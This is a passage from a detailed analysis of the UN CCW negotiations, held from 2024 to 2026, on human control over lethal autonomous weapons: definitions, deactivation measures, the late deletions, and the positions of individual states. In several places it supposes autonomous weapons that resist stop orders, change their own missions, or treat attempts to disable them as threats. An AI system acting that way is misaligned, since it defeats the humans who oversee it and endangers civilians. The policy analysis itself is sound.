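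India's position shows that a strict treaty and a milder CCW protocol can coexist. India has not joined the mine ban, but it told the First Committee that it had stopped producing undetectable mines and had made its anti-personnel mines detectable, as the protocol requires. This case does not support Russia's warning that a second process would ruin the first.

The record on cluster munitions supports Russia's position better. After the Oslo treaty, CCW members kept negotiating a weaker protocol that the United States wanted and that would have covered some of the largest stockpiles. In 2011 about fifty governments, many of them members of the Oslo treaty, opposed it because they feared it would make cluster munitions respectable again. The talks collapsed, and neither text bound the major holders. Governments that left the CCW to write a treaty on autonomous weapons would face the same choice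 if CCW talks later produced a weaker text.

The mine ban has also weakened. By late 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states had moved to leave it because they feared a Russian attack. Governments may be less willing to give up autonomous weapons than they were to give up anti-personnel mines in 1997. Those mines were old, cheap weapons that most armies could manage without, but autonomous weapons are new, and the war in Ukraine has convinced many commanders that they will need them.

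A rule that operators must be able to stop a weapon is less restrictive than a ban, which makes the case for acting without the major powers somewhat stronger. Most armies buy their advanced weapons abroad. If a hundred countries could not lawfully buy autonomous weapons without a tested means of stopping them, manufacturers in non-member states would have a commercial reason to include one. The major powers, which will probably have the largest fleets, could still order versions without it.

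Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification policy at the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen that the states most committed to binding rules are increasingly prepared to pursue them elsewhere. He thinks their decision will depend on what the Geneva talks produce in 2027 and 2028 and on the majority's political will. In either forum, states would probably start from the text that the expert group has drafted since 2024. In September 2025, 42 countries had called that text a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 had, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

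## The draft text negotiated in Geneva from 2024 to July 2026

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the expert group from 2024 to 2026, drafted that text with a small team. States had asked him for "elements of an instrument" but given him no draft to start from. He sent delegations written questions, held online consultations in May and June 2024, and condensed what he heard into a short document dated 26 July. According to the United Nations' *Chair's summary* (2024), he presented it on the understanding that "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed". A delegation could therefore help improve a paragraph without committing to accept it.

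In his May 2025 briefing to UN members in New York, *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, In den Bosch called the document his "best guess" at what a future instrument might contain. It became known as the rolling text because he planned to update it at every formal session, twice a year. Diplomats from Australia, Brazil, the Philippines and Switzerland helped him sound out other governments. The text had five parts, which he called boxes: a definition, existing law, prohibitions and regulations, further measures such as testing, and accountability.

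This method suited a group that decides by consensus, because the chair could try out a change before everyone had agreed to it. Phrases could also appear or disappear without a formal decision. At the end of the August 2024 session, several delegations complained that they were seeing the new definition for the first time and did not know where some of its wording came from.

New versions followed in November 2024, on 12 May and 18 December 2025, and on 5 June 2026. On 7 July 2026, according to UNODA's list of documents (2026), in den Bosch circulated a draft of the group's final report, in which the elements became paragraphs 25 to 46. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a set of automatic transcripts of that year's meetings, records him telling delegates in March that he would see it as a failure if the group could report only a good discussion.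 Pakistan wanted the elements in an annex, to avoid a repeat of 2023, when delegates had deleted almost everything late at night.

### The definition and the prohibitions of December 2025

A fairly late version of the draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) of 18 December 2025, characterises a LAWS as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. The November 2024 version said only "integrated combination". Article 36's *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the 'rolling text'* (2025) warned that this could imply a single physical unit, when the sensor, the computer and the launcher may be miles apart. The word "functionally" addresses that concern.

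A weapon still meets the definition even if an operator has set the parameters of its targets, so the drone that a commander sends into a valley at 10:00 to look for armoured vehicles is a LAWS. The definition also covers weapons that only damage objects, despite the word "lethal".

The definition had also become narrower in other ways. In November 2024 it covered systems that "identify and/or select, and engage" a target, whereas the December 2025 version lists all three functions. If a human identifies forty vehicles as hostile and the machine chooses which to strike, a government could argue that the rules do not apply because the machine did not identify the targets. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) raised a similar concern about the word "identify".

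An earlier deletion may matter more. The first version also covered weapons that need only "nominal human input" after activation. This would have included a weapon whose operator presses "fire" whenever a computer prompts her. Article 36 (2024) supported the sentence as a guard against bad-faith loopholes. Other delegations found "nominal" open to different interpretations, and in den Bosch left the sentence out of the version he circulated at the end of the August 2024 session. It was still missing in December 2025.

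The prohibitions mostly repeat existing law. The December version bans the use of LAWS that cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate or otherwise cannot comply with IHL. It also bans using LAWS if their effects cannot be "anticipated and limited" as IHL requires, and it bans attacks on civilians. States "shall refrain" from making or acquiring systems that cannot comply, but may keep a few for training and developing countermeasures. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that the chair took this exception from the treaty on cluster munitions. Some participants called it a loophole, and one pointed out that the chair had left out that treaty's reporting duties.

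The July 2024 draft banned LAWS that operate "without appropriate control or human judgement", and Digital Watch found a similar ban in the version of 8 November 2024. Article 36 welcomed the combination of this ban and a duty to keep control. In the December 2025 version only the duty remained, and Human Rights Watch asked for the ban to be restored. The ban would have made a weapon that nobody could control unlawful for that reason alone. Without it, a state that fielded such a weapon would have neglected some recommended measures, and a critic would have to show that the weapon broke another rule to establish that it was unlawful.

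### The control clause, measure by measure

The control clause is in Box III of the December version, and its force depends largely on its verbs. Under paragraph 6, context-appropriate human judgement and control "is needed" to ensure compliance with international law, which describes a need but gives no one a duty. Under paragraph 7, states "should ensure" this judgement and control through five measures, "inter alia", so the list is open-ended. Under paragraph 8, the prohibitions, requirements and measures "must be taken into account" when states design, develop and use LAWS.

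The clause's only "must" is therefore a duty to consider. An army that considered an off switch and rejected it as too heavy could claim to have met paragraph 8. On this wording, governments would have a clearer duty to find out who was responsible for a wrongful attack than to be able to stop it, because under the box on accountability they "must ensure" that individuals are accountable and that incidents are investigated.

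**A responsible chain of command.** Under measure A, people in a chain of command operate the weapon, and a human assesses the legal obligations, particularly the effects of the functions that identify, select and engage targets. They must also give "due regard" to ethics. The measure doesn't specify when the human must make the assessment, so the commander of the valley drone could make hers at 10:00 and never repeat it.

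**Limits on the operation.** Under Measure B, states should ensure that the people responsible can adequately anticipate and control the weapon's effects. States can do this by restricting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements that the weapon may undertake by itself. The draft contains no figures, so a state could limit the duration to half an hour or to a month. The number of engagements is the easiest of these limits to build into hardware, because a drone that carries one missile can strike only once, whatever its software does.

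**No significant change of mission parameters.** Under measure C, the system must not be able to change its mission parameters "significantly" without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission. Earlier versions covered any modification, and participants in the January 2026 consultation understandably objected to the qualifier. Extending a drone's search by 500 metres may seem minor, but it could be enough to reach a village. The measure also does not address small changes that could add up to a large one.

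**Deactivation.** Under Measure D, states should ensure that LAWS can be deactivated "in a timely manner and/or" that they contain mechanisms to destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves. Because of the "or", a weapon that nobody can recall would comply if it switched itself off when its battery ran low. The July 2024 version offered the same alternative, but its first option specified deactivation "by a human operator". Those words were gone by December 2025, so neither option now requires that a person be able to deactivate the weapon. The text also doesn't define "timely", which would have to mean within a few seconds for the drone about to fire beside an ambulance.

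**A perimeter and military objects.** Measure E limits LAWS to "a defined perimeter" and to "military objects", to reduce the risk to civilians. Lawyers normally say "military objectives", and the versions of November 2024 and May 2025 restricted the weapons to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks and radars. The ICRC treats measure E as another form of that restriction, but "military objects" might also include a civilian bus while soldiers are riding in it. Either way, the measure mentions only objects, which at least suggests that LAWS should not target people. Article 36 understood the November 2024 restriction as an attempt to address weapons that target people.

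### What changed by July 2026

The control clause became paragraph 36 of the July 2026 draft report, with four measures instead of five. The table compares this version with the first version and the December version.

| Element | July 2024 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human role | Appropriate control and human judgement | Context-appropriate human judgement and control | Human judgement and control |
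| Types of target | Limited | Limited, and only "military objects" | Limited |
| Number of engagements | Limited | Limited | Limited |
| Changes to mission parameters by the system | None without appropriate control and human judgement | No significant change without human intervention | No substantial change during operations unless a human makes or authorises it |
| Stopping the weapon | Deactivation by a human operator, and/or self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation | Timely deactivation, and/or the same built-in mechanisms | Timely deactivation or neutralisation |

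Measure E was the most concrete loss. In August 2026, the ICRC asked states to restore the rule limiting targets to military objectives by nature. By then the draft had also lost the looser phrase "military objects". Under the draft, a state could set its own limit on types of target and include vehicles that civilians also use.

Human Rights Watch had objected in January that the December version no longer required the effects of LAWS to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Paragraph 39(c) of the July draft restored these requirements for the weapon's operation and functioning. The draft also called for tests in realistic and variable conditions. If the tests included stop commands, these provisions could help keep a weapon that failed to respond to them out of service.

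In August, in den Bosch suggested further changes, splitting the clause across paragraphs 36 to 38 and putting the measures in paragraph 38. In the United Nations transcript of 1 September, he explained that he had deleted the limit on the number of engagements because states had not agreed on it and the text already mentioned the scale of the operation. He deliberately avoided "must" and "should". He also changed "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement", nearly his original wording from July 2024.

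Ireland preferred the June version. Switzerland, according to that afternoon's United Nations transcript, thought the group had reduced the practical measures considerably, "perhaps already too much", but supported the chair's wording to save what was left. Egypt defended the limit on engagements as one of the few safeguards in the text that anyone could count and verify. Czechia gave the best argument for dropping it, that a system defending against many incoming missiles may have to fire many times within seconds. But the limit could be high, and Norway suggested requiring a new authorisation once a weapon had reached it.

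### Judgement, control and context

The word order matters because it affects which nouns "human" describes. Most readers will take it to cover both nouns in "human judgement and control", but "control and human judgement" could allow software to exercise the control. Pakistan argued that people always take the measures of control, because they set the area and the target profile and keep the ability to deactivate the weapon. If "human" applied only to judgement, a reader might conclude that a machine could control itself.

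The United States would not accept the term "human control", and in March 2026 its delegation proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* (Varella, 2026). In September it argued that IHL requires people to make certain judgements in good faith with the information they have, and that they carry out those judgements through control, which may be automated and may come before the weapon is used. It added that weapons have contained automated controls for decades and that no customary rule makes human control a separate standard. Suppose a commander sends an autonomous weapon against tanks in an empty desert, having checked that no civilians can enter. Under the American position, she could comply with the law without a radio link to the weapon, whereas a general duty of human control might put her in breach even though she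 had endangered no civilian.

The American proposals weakened the text on some points but not others. The US delegation called three measures always necessary: a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the expected effects, and steps to limit civilian harm. It also thought that saying people "can" limit a weapon's effects was not enough, since the law requires them to do so. But it objected to "timely" deactivation because IHL sets no general time limits. It instead proposed deactivation "to the extent feasible" once a weapon no longer serves its military purpose, a formula from the CCW's protocol on mines. It also suggested measures to redirect, suspend or cancel engagements already under way, but only where feasible.

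Russia accepted the words "human judgement and control" but held that each state should choose its own methods of exercising them. It therefore saw the measures as examples, and on that basis accepted the one on deactivation as drafted. Its main objection was to making a weapon's anticipated effects a test of proper control. It asked who would decide whether a commander had predicted them correctly. Ukraine replied that international criminal courts already use the standard of a reasonable military commander. This is a good answer because the rule of proportionality also depends on the harm a commander expects. Russia's broader, more practical point is that armies differ in their equipment and command structures and may achieve the same result by different means. But if each state can choose any method, other states will find it hard to show that its choice is inadequate.

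China wanted human control at the core of the clause and regarded judgement as part of it, whereas the United States rejected the word "control". But China asked to delete the references to scale, duration and area, limits that give control much of its practical meaning. It would have kept only the types of target, arguing that forces can comply with IHL in different ways in different battles. It described legal obligations as an internal affair without a uniform standard. It noted that some small weapons deactivate automatically when they lose contact, and proposed that developers include deactivation and self-destruction capabilities "as needed".

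India could accept "control and human judgement" but wanted to introduce the list of measures with "where necessary", as in the group's 2023 report. It pointed out that operators cannot always deactivate a weapon in time, because this depends on the weapon's design, and that they may be able to redirect it instead. Finland similarly argued that every weapon has a point of no return. Both are right about a missile in its last twenty seconds of flight, but less convincing about a drone that searches a valley for half an hour, since its designers decide whether it can receive an order to stop. A rule could allow for a point of no return and still require a working stop command before it.

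Türkiye agreed that human control was valuable as policy but denied that it was an established rule of customary law. It wanted a sentence that the chair had removed in August, confirming that the text "does not imply constant direct human control". It also wanted weapons to have more freedom to change their own parameters when the enemy jams communications, so that they can defend themselves, navigate safely and finish their missions. Jamming makes this a real military need, but this freedom would be dangerous in a system that had begun to act against its commanders, because it would have the most room to change its mission when they were least able to correct it. According to the United Nations, Türkiye also refused in its closing statement to treat the group's work as a step towards a binding instrument.

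### The case for naming control

Many delegations wanted the text to name human control and spell out the measures for ensuring it. Sweden and Belgium reminded the group that "human judgement and control" was itself a compromise, since they and many others had first asked for "meaningful human control". Norway argued that autonomy lets armies delegate more and more tasks to machines, so the text should secure the human role explicitly. In its view, people must apply the law to the facts and be able to make the weapon act on their conclusion. Belgium had said in March that commanders and manufacturers wanted clear rules because they may be held accountable when a weapon goes wrong.

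These states could admit that no customary rule requires human control over a weapon. The ICRC agreed that IHL does not necessarily require direct control of the weapon, only control of its effects in a particular attack. But the group's task was to formulate elements of a new instrument. Pakistan said in March that states should judge the safeguards by whether they meet the new problems, rather than by whether the same words appear in IHL. Ireland said that the CCW exists because general principles need elaboration when technology changes. The American objection is therefore strong against the claim that existing law contains a general duty of human control, but weaker against a proposal to create one.

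In den Bosch introduced the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" in May 2025 because most delegations thought the necessary level depended on the situation. He said that an operator who merely took a device out of its box had "probably not" intervened, but he could not say where the line should be. Sri Lanka feared that armed forces would cite the operational context to justify less control. The United States also disliked the phrase, but wanted to replace it with a list of factors, including the operational context, the weapon's capabilities and human limitations.

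Stop Killer Robots argued that the level of control should always be the same, namely sufficient, while the measures needed to achieve it may vary. A ship's gun and a drone over a town would then need different measures, but a difficult context would not exempt either from the requirement. States would still have to agree on what "sufficient" means, so the list of measures matters as much as the word itself.

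### A decision beforehand or a lasting ability to act

The dispute became most intense over a sentence that in den Bosch had added in August. Under it, human beings would exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determined from the anticipated effects that the attack would comply with IHL. He meant the condition to keep human judgement in the clause. Israel and the United States objected that the law does not always require a specific determination, while New Zealand, Norway and Pakistan feared that a single determination before activation would satisfy the condition.

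Ireland proposed a replacement that would require people, however they exercised control, to retain the judgement needed to determine that the weapon's effects would comply with IHL and "the capacity to give effect to that judgment throughout the operation of the system". Ireland stressed that this did not mean constant direct control. It wanted to prevent a single decision before activation from substituting for human judgement indefinitely, because the longer a weapon operates by itself, the less that decision reflects the situation in which it strikes.

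Pakistan argued that the American approach required care, which is a standard of conduct, while this proposal required capacity, which is an ability to act. A commander who only had to act with care could study the valley, choose a short search and send out the drone in good faith. She would have fulfilled her duty even if the drone then carried on despite her order to stop. If she had to retain the capacity to give effect to her judgement, the drone's failure to stop would itself show that the requirement was no longer met. The Irish wording did not mention systems that work against their operators, but it came closer to covering them than the measure on deactivation, which only calls for states to provide a deactivation function.

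Brazil, Mexico, Panama and others supported the proposal, and France found parts of it promising. Singapore replied that nobody could intervene meaningfully in an air-defence system that has seconds to respond. Germany liked most of the sentence but suggested deleting "throughout the operation of the system" because the words might imply constant oversight, and Finland agreed. Norway thought the phrase meant only that people must be able to act on a judgement when the law required them to make one, for example when circumstances changed during an attack.

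Under Norway's reading, an operator would not have to approve each shot of a ship's gun, which answers much of the objection. Germany's proposed deletion would have made the sentence easier to accept, but also easier to satisfy with a decision made before launch. When the meeting closed that evening, with three days of the session left, in den Bosch told delegates that they were "not in a very comfortable position" on these paragraphs.

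## The text agreed by consensus in September 2026

The expert group adopted its final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, in the early hours of 5 September 2026. The official date is 4 September because in den Bosch had suggested that delegates "stop the clock", a diplomatic convention of treating a meeting as still taking place on its last scheduled day. After twelve years of talks, governments agreed for the first time on what a lethal autonomous weapon system is. They also agreed that control and human judgement are needed to comply with the law. But they dropped several safeguards in the final days. It is unclear from accounts by the chair, several governments and Human Rights Watch whether the adopted text still calls for a way to deactivate a weapon.

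### The last two days

In den Bosch circulated a revised draft on the morning of 3 September, having removed one paragraph himself. According to the United Nations (2026) transcript of that day's meeting, Austria said the paragraph covered manufacturing and other issues, so it was probably the successor to the December 2025 rule under which states "shall refrain" from making or acquiring weapons that cannot comply with IHL. Some delegations objected to "shall" as treaty language. In den Bosch feared that "should" would weaken existing obligations, so he left the matter to any future negotiations. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the removal.

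Most of the delegations that spoke could accept the draft anyway. South Korea told the others that they were "actually there". Switzerland called the text a minimum basis for moving forward and warned that further deletions could put the whole package at risk. Russia asked for more fine-tuning. The United States was satisfied with the draft's structure of prohibitions and regulations, but still wanted the text to state legal principles accurately and to make clear where something was not a legal principle. It called this a technical exercise. In den Bosch agreed that the law had to be right, but warned against overdoing it.

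On 4 September, two diplomatic sources told Reuters that the United States and Russia had proposed late changes and deletions. In *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, Le Poidevin (2026) also quoted a senior diplomat as saying that the American position had hardened over the previous six months. Washington now favoured something closer to guidelines than a treaty. It had formally asked at least six governments for their support, which one diplomat took as a sign that it was trying to reach consensus.

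On 26 September, the Washington Post published the most detailed account of the final day, drawing on documents and three people familiar with the talks. According to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), a summary of that article, American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the document, with the UN's cameras off and civil society observers out of the room. Each delegation had about ten legal experts, nearly double the number many other countries sent. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026), another summary, adds that the changes came too fast for smaller delegations to follow comfortably.

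### What the delegations deleted

Human Rights Watch found that the final version no longer mentioned predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. The text also dropped references to ethical considerations and to the design and development of weapons, and referred only to IHL where it had previously covered international law in general.

The first four words had been in paragraph 39 of the July draft. Predictability and reliability concern whether a weapon consistently does what its users expect. Explainability and traceability matter mostly after an attack, when investigators want to know why the weapon chose a target and who was responsible. The ICRC had argued in August that human control would not be meaningful without adequate predictability and reliability. According to the United Nations' *6th Meeting* (2026), Mexico had welcomed three of the four words on 2 September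 and wanted tests that reflected how unpredictable real combat is.

In den Bosch acknowledged on 3 September that some delegations considered these words neither agreed terms of IHL nor terms with a shared meaning. He tried to keep them by adding an explanation of each, but they were no longer in the text by the end of the session. When he presented the adopted report a week later, he described a requirement that people be able to understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. This is a weaker standard. Suppose tests show that a drone fails to stop when ordered on one flight in fifty. Its commander understands the weapon and could claim to have met the requirement, whereas a duty to ensure reliability would have given her government a reason to fix the fault before using the drone.

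Removing "design and development" has a similar effect, because engineers have to build in a way of stopping a weapon long before anyone uses it. A rule about use can still prevent the use of a weapon that lacks this feature, but it applies only once a government has paid for the weapon and wants to use it. The text still covers the earlier stages to some extent, since in den Bosch described its risk-reduction measures as relevant throughout a weapon's life.

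Narrowing the applicable law to IHL matters most outside war. Human Rights Watch had praised the July wording in its 1 September statement, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), because "applicable international law" included human rights law, which limits how police may use force.

The Washington Post reported one more deletion, of a provision requiring humans to review targets identified by AI before an attack. This deletion is the hardest to match to a specific provision, though it sounds like the most serious. Human Rights Watch does not list it, and neither IANS nor NV quotes the deleted words. A duty to check every target would also have been odd in a text about weapons that, by definition, identify, select and engage targets without an operator, because it would have brought a human back into the process. The newspaper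 may have meant the July measure under which a human in the chain of command assesses the legal obligations. A commander could have made that assessment before launch. If so, the negotiators removed less than the news reports suggest.

### Who wanted the changes

Human Rights Watch blamed "certain states, including Russia and the United States". It could compare the drafts, but its staff had not been in the room on the last day. Austria's diplomats could attend that day, and they told a preparatory meeting the following week that "a few delegations", which they did not name, had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. Together with the accounts of the sources who spoke to Reuters and The Washington Post, these statements are strong evidence that the two governments led the effort to change the text. It is much less clear which government asked for each deletion.

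The State Department and the Russian Foreign Ministry did not answer The Washington Post's questions, but the United Nations transcript of the preparatory meeting shows that both governments welcomed the result. The American delegation called it a collective success and singled out the definition and the paragraphs explaining why compliance with IHL requires control and human judgement. It said that, for lack of time, the group had not reached consensus on the details of how existing rules apply or on when states should review modified weapons.

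Russia repeated its view that existing law is enough and that each state should choose its own methods of control, though it called human control an important means of ensuring compliance.

Neither delegation explained its objection to "predictable" or "reliable". The American demand to separate law from everything else suggests one reason. No general rule of IHL explicitly requires weapons to be reliable, so a text that presented reliability as a legal duty could mislead. But the group could have kept the words as recommended practice. The United States applies the same standard at home, where President Trump's memorandum of June 2026 requires national-security AI to be "reliable" and "controllable". The United States may have been unwilling to let other governments judge whether its weapons met that standard.

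Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch warned that the changes could mean machines making life-and-death decisions without human control. Because of the deletions, a government that wants "reliable" in a treaty can no longer cite it as agreed language in later negotiations, and has to persuade the delegations that removed it. The deletions did not make any unlawful weapon lawful, because the report could not change the law.

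### Did the ability to deactivate a weapon survive?

The July draft listed four measures of human control, and Human Rights Watch asked states on 1 September to keep all of them. The table compares those measures, and the general requirement above them, with what participants and observers have disclosed about the later text.

| Element | July 2026 draft | What is known of the later text |
|---|---|---|
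| General requirement | Human judgement and control | Control and human judgement, exercised "directly or indirectly" |
| Chain of command | A human can assess legal obligations and ethical considerations | Chain of command still present on 3 September; ethics deleted by the end |
| Limits on the operation | Scale, type of target, time, space and number of engagements | Chair had dropped the number of engagements in August; final limits not quoted |
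| Changes to mission parameters | No substantial change unless a human makes or authorises it | "Material" replaced "substantial" on 3 September; France later listed the limits as missing |
| Stopping the weapon | Timely deactivation or neutralisation | Final wording not quoted; not among the losses listed by Human Rights Watch or France |

None of these sources quotes the adopted wording on deactivation, so it is unconfirmed whether the measure survived, but there are reasons to think some version did. Human Rights Watch had named it as something to protect and would have had reason to complain if it had disappeared. Russia had accepted the measure as drafted on 1 September, and the United States had proposed a looser version. No major opponent of the text is known to have wanted deactivation removed entirely.

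This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Human Rights Watch's list of deletions is short and omits the limits on changing mission parameters, which France considered missing from the adopted report. Panama regretted the absence of measures giving practical guidance on how to apply human judgement and control, a description that would fit deactivation. Switzerland and Austria also regretted losses without listing them all. If the deactivation measure did survive, the American qualifier "to the extent feasible" may have been added to it.

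There is better evidence about the verb. A few hours before the adoption, Türkiye listed paragraphs in which the text used "must". It included paragraph 37, on legal reviews, but not paragraph 36, which then contained the measures of control. Türkiye said that its list was incomplete, so the omission does not prove that paragraph 36 lacked the word. But in den Bosch had avoided both "must" and "should" there earlier in the week, and the American delegation later spoke of measures that "can support" compliance. A surviving measure on deactivation was therefore probably one of several ways to exercise control, not something every state had to provide.

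What happened to the measure on mission parameters is almost as important. Türkiye still referred to it, in paragraph 36(d), early in the evening of 4 September. The following week, France listed limits on a system's changes to its own mission parameters among the subjects missing from the report. Either the delegations deleted the measure that night or France thought that what remained was too weak to count. If they deleted it, the text lost its most direct safeguard against a weapon that gives itself a new task, which is one way a system could begin to defect.

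The general requirement also moved towards the American position. Human Rights Watch had asked for the word "human" to apply to both "judgement" and "control". Türkiye and the United States referred to "control and human judgement", a word order that allows software to exercise the control. Italy confirmed that control may be direct or indirect. When summarising the clause, neither in den Bosch nor the American delegation mentioned Ireland's proposal that people keep the capacity to act on their judgement for as long as the weapon operates.

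### Which weapons the text covers

Paragraph 25 defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological ...". The combination must be capable of finding, choosing and attacking a target without intervention by its operator, and the attack must be of a kind that "results in loss of life".

Before the adoption, in den Bosch read into the record how the group understood this paragraph. According to the United Nations transcript, the words "capable of" apply to everything after them, including the manner of attack. The weapon's designed purpose and main function are irrelevant. The group had considered but not adopted proposals based on purpose and function. A government therefore could not escape the rules by describing a drone as an anti-radar weapon if the drone could also kill the radar's crew. When in den Bosch invited comments, only Türkiye took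 the floor, and it spoke about other paragraphs.

The reference to loss of life reflects a long dispute over the word "lethal". In 2025, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, China, Israel, Russia and the United States were among the few states that insisted on keeping the word because it was in the group's mandate and title. The December 2025 version nevertheless covered weapons that only damage objects. Under paragraph 25, a device that could only disable small uncrewed aircraft would probably fall outside the definition, but few missiles or armed drones would, because almost all of them can kill people.

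The definition also excludes a weapon if the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined a "specific group of targets". In den Bosch gave the example of a particular formation they have identified. If they have chosen only a category, such as armoured vehicles, and the system decides which ones to attack, the definition covers the weapon. The US directive draws almost the same line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons.

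Because of this exclusion, the text covers a drone that searches a valley for armoured vehicles but not one sent against a chosen column of tanks, even though nobody can call the second drone back. None of the elements would apply to the second drone, including any measure on deactivation that remained.

It is also unclear how the exclusion fits with the capability test. The drone sent against the column may be able to search for other targets by itself, which should make it an autonomous weapon whatever its task that day. But the exclusion depends on what people decided about a particular attack. In den Bosch told delegates to read the sentences together and consistently, but did not explain which one prevails. He also did not say how long a human choice lasts, so the case of the scattered tank formation that Noah Tan described remains unsettled here too.

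Sari raised a different problem in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). Early drafts described the parts of a weapon system as integrated. Later drafts described them as functionally integrated, which meant that a component belonged to the system only if the weapon needed it to work. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery is not part of the system, because the battery can fire without the data. In den Bosch held that "operating together" conveys the same meaning and avoids words that delegations understood differently.

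Sari doubts this. Modern forces connect many sensors, computers and launchers in a network. One sensor may find a target, an analysis program may confirm it, and whichever launcher is best placed may fire. The next attack may use a different combination, so nobody can list in advance the parts that make up "the weapon". Because the definition depends on capability, it might include equipment that only could contribute to an attack, and states might have to put that equipment through the legal review required for new weapons. Sari does not think this breadth is necessarily a flaw, but he thinks it is unclear whether governments intended it.

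His criticism also applies to deactivation. An operator can switch off a single drone, but if the system is a changing network, a rule that she must be able to deactivate "the system" leaves it unclear whether that means the launcher, the program that picks the targets or everything connected to them. With the older wording, lawyers would have had a firmer test of which parts belonged together, though it would not have resolved the question completely.

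### Türkiye's reservations and the legal weight of the text

Türkiye joined the consensus on conditions that it asked the chair to record. It declared that references to control and human judgement create no legal standard beyond existing IHL and do not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. It added that the measure on mission parameters does not rule out autonomous functions, including self-protection and navigation, as long as the system stays within parameters that a human has authorised beforehand.

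The first condition is hard to dispute, because even Ireland had not asked for constant direct control. The second could matter more, because "self-protection" is a broad term. It covers a ship's defensive gun that fires at incoming missiles to protect itself and its crew, and few would want that gun to wait for permission each time. But it can also describe a drone that evades whatever threatens its mission, and a system that had stopped obeying might treat an attempt to disable it as a threat. Türkiye's condition does not expressly exclude that case. The requirement of prior human authorisation limits it, provided that an order to stop always takes priority under the parameters.

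Türkiye also declared that nothing in the report requires governments to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. Companies have an interest in keeping these private. Without access to them, a foreign inspector who wanted to know whether a stop command could fail would have to rely on tests or the manufacturer's word.

The statement gives one government's reading of the text. It doesn't bind anyone else, but other governments that oppose new rules can adopt the same reading. The chair's explanation of paragraph 25 carries more weight because he presented it as the understanding on which the whole group had proceeded. Neither statement is final, because no court or committee is responsible for interpreting the report.

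The text has no legal force of its own. France and Portugal reminded delegates on 3 September that they were not writing a treaty, and the report recommends that the Review Conference endorse the elements "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". Even a "must" in the text adds nothing to a state's obligations. Türkiye reads such wording as only restating duties that a state already has, and those duties vary. Türkiye, for example, has not joined Additional Protocol I. The report does not oblige a government to be able to stop its weapons after launch unless IHL already does.

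Panama regretted what it called very important gaps in the text, but concluded that because the elements are not binding, no government can use them to weaken its existing obligations, such as the ban on indiscriminate attacks. Diplomats in Geneva deleted the word "reliable" from the text, but a state that fielded an unreliable weapon could not use that deletion as a defense.

### A "monumental result", or below expectations

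The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, announced on 5 September that 128 states had reached consensus on the text. The document was not yet public, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), so outsiders could not judge it. The governments gave their assessments at the preparatory meeting the following week.

In den Bosch called the set of elements "a monumental result". He stressed that it was nobody's preferred outcome, that every delegation had made difficult concessions, and that this should not count as a loss. He considered the consensus itself part of the achievement, along with the understanding that delegations had built over 30 days of formal meetings.

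Austria considered the level of ambition "quite below our expectations". It complained that important paragraphs had been deleted and that wording the group had worked on for three years had fundamentally changed. But it also called the common understanding "no minor feat" and described the elements as a solid basis for negotiating a protocol. Italy had also begun the process with higher ambitions, but recognised the importance of what the group had agreed.

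In den Bosch judged the text against his mandate, which was to produce elements by consensus. He did so, with the United States, Russia, China and India all agreeing. Austria compared the text with the draft that it and most other delegations could have accepted on 3 September. By that standard, the changes made on the last night were a clear setback, especially for anyone who wanted proof that a weapon would respond reliably to its commanders. Human Rights Watch listed the deletions but still judged the text a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

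## The November 2026 Review Conference and its mandate

The expert group's mandate ended with its September report, so the CCW's Seventh Review Conference had to decide what to do with the agreed elements. The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 under Julian Thöni, Switzerland's disarmament ambassador, and ran past its scheduled end into the early hours of 21 November. Most of the states present wanted to negotiate a binding protocol. Delegates endorsed the elements and instructed the expert group to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, but left open whether it would be binding.

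### What governments wanted

The United States proposed a non-binding document in a working paper of 4 November. According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report that draws on the conference documents, the United States argued that governments could revise such a document more easily as technology and military practice changed, and could apply it immediately, without ratification. It also argued that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians if armed forces use them properly, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

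In 2023 the United States objected mainly to the timing, and the State Department told Breaking Defense (2023) that states still seemed to have basic disagreements. That objection weakened when states agreed on a definition in September 2026, but the newer arguments, about revision and speed, would apply however much states agreed on. The point about revision is good because amending a protocol takes another round of consensus and ratification. The point about speed is weaker, since the United States wanted until the end of 2029 just to produce a first version.

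Russia continued to hold that existing law was enough, while Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama asked on 13 November for a new protocol within a year. They argued that governments should settle the remaining issues in negotiations instead of repeating the same discussions. Another proposal, which became the main one at the conference, allowed two years for a protocol.

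| Proposal or decision | Product | Deadline | Meeting days | Total days before the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year | 30 |
| Seven states | New protocol | Draft for the 2027 annual meeting | 25 in 2027 | 25 |
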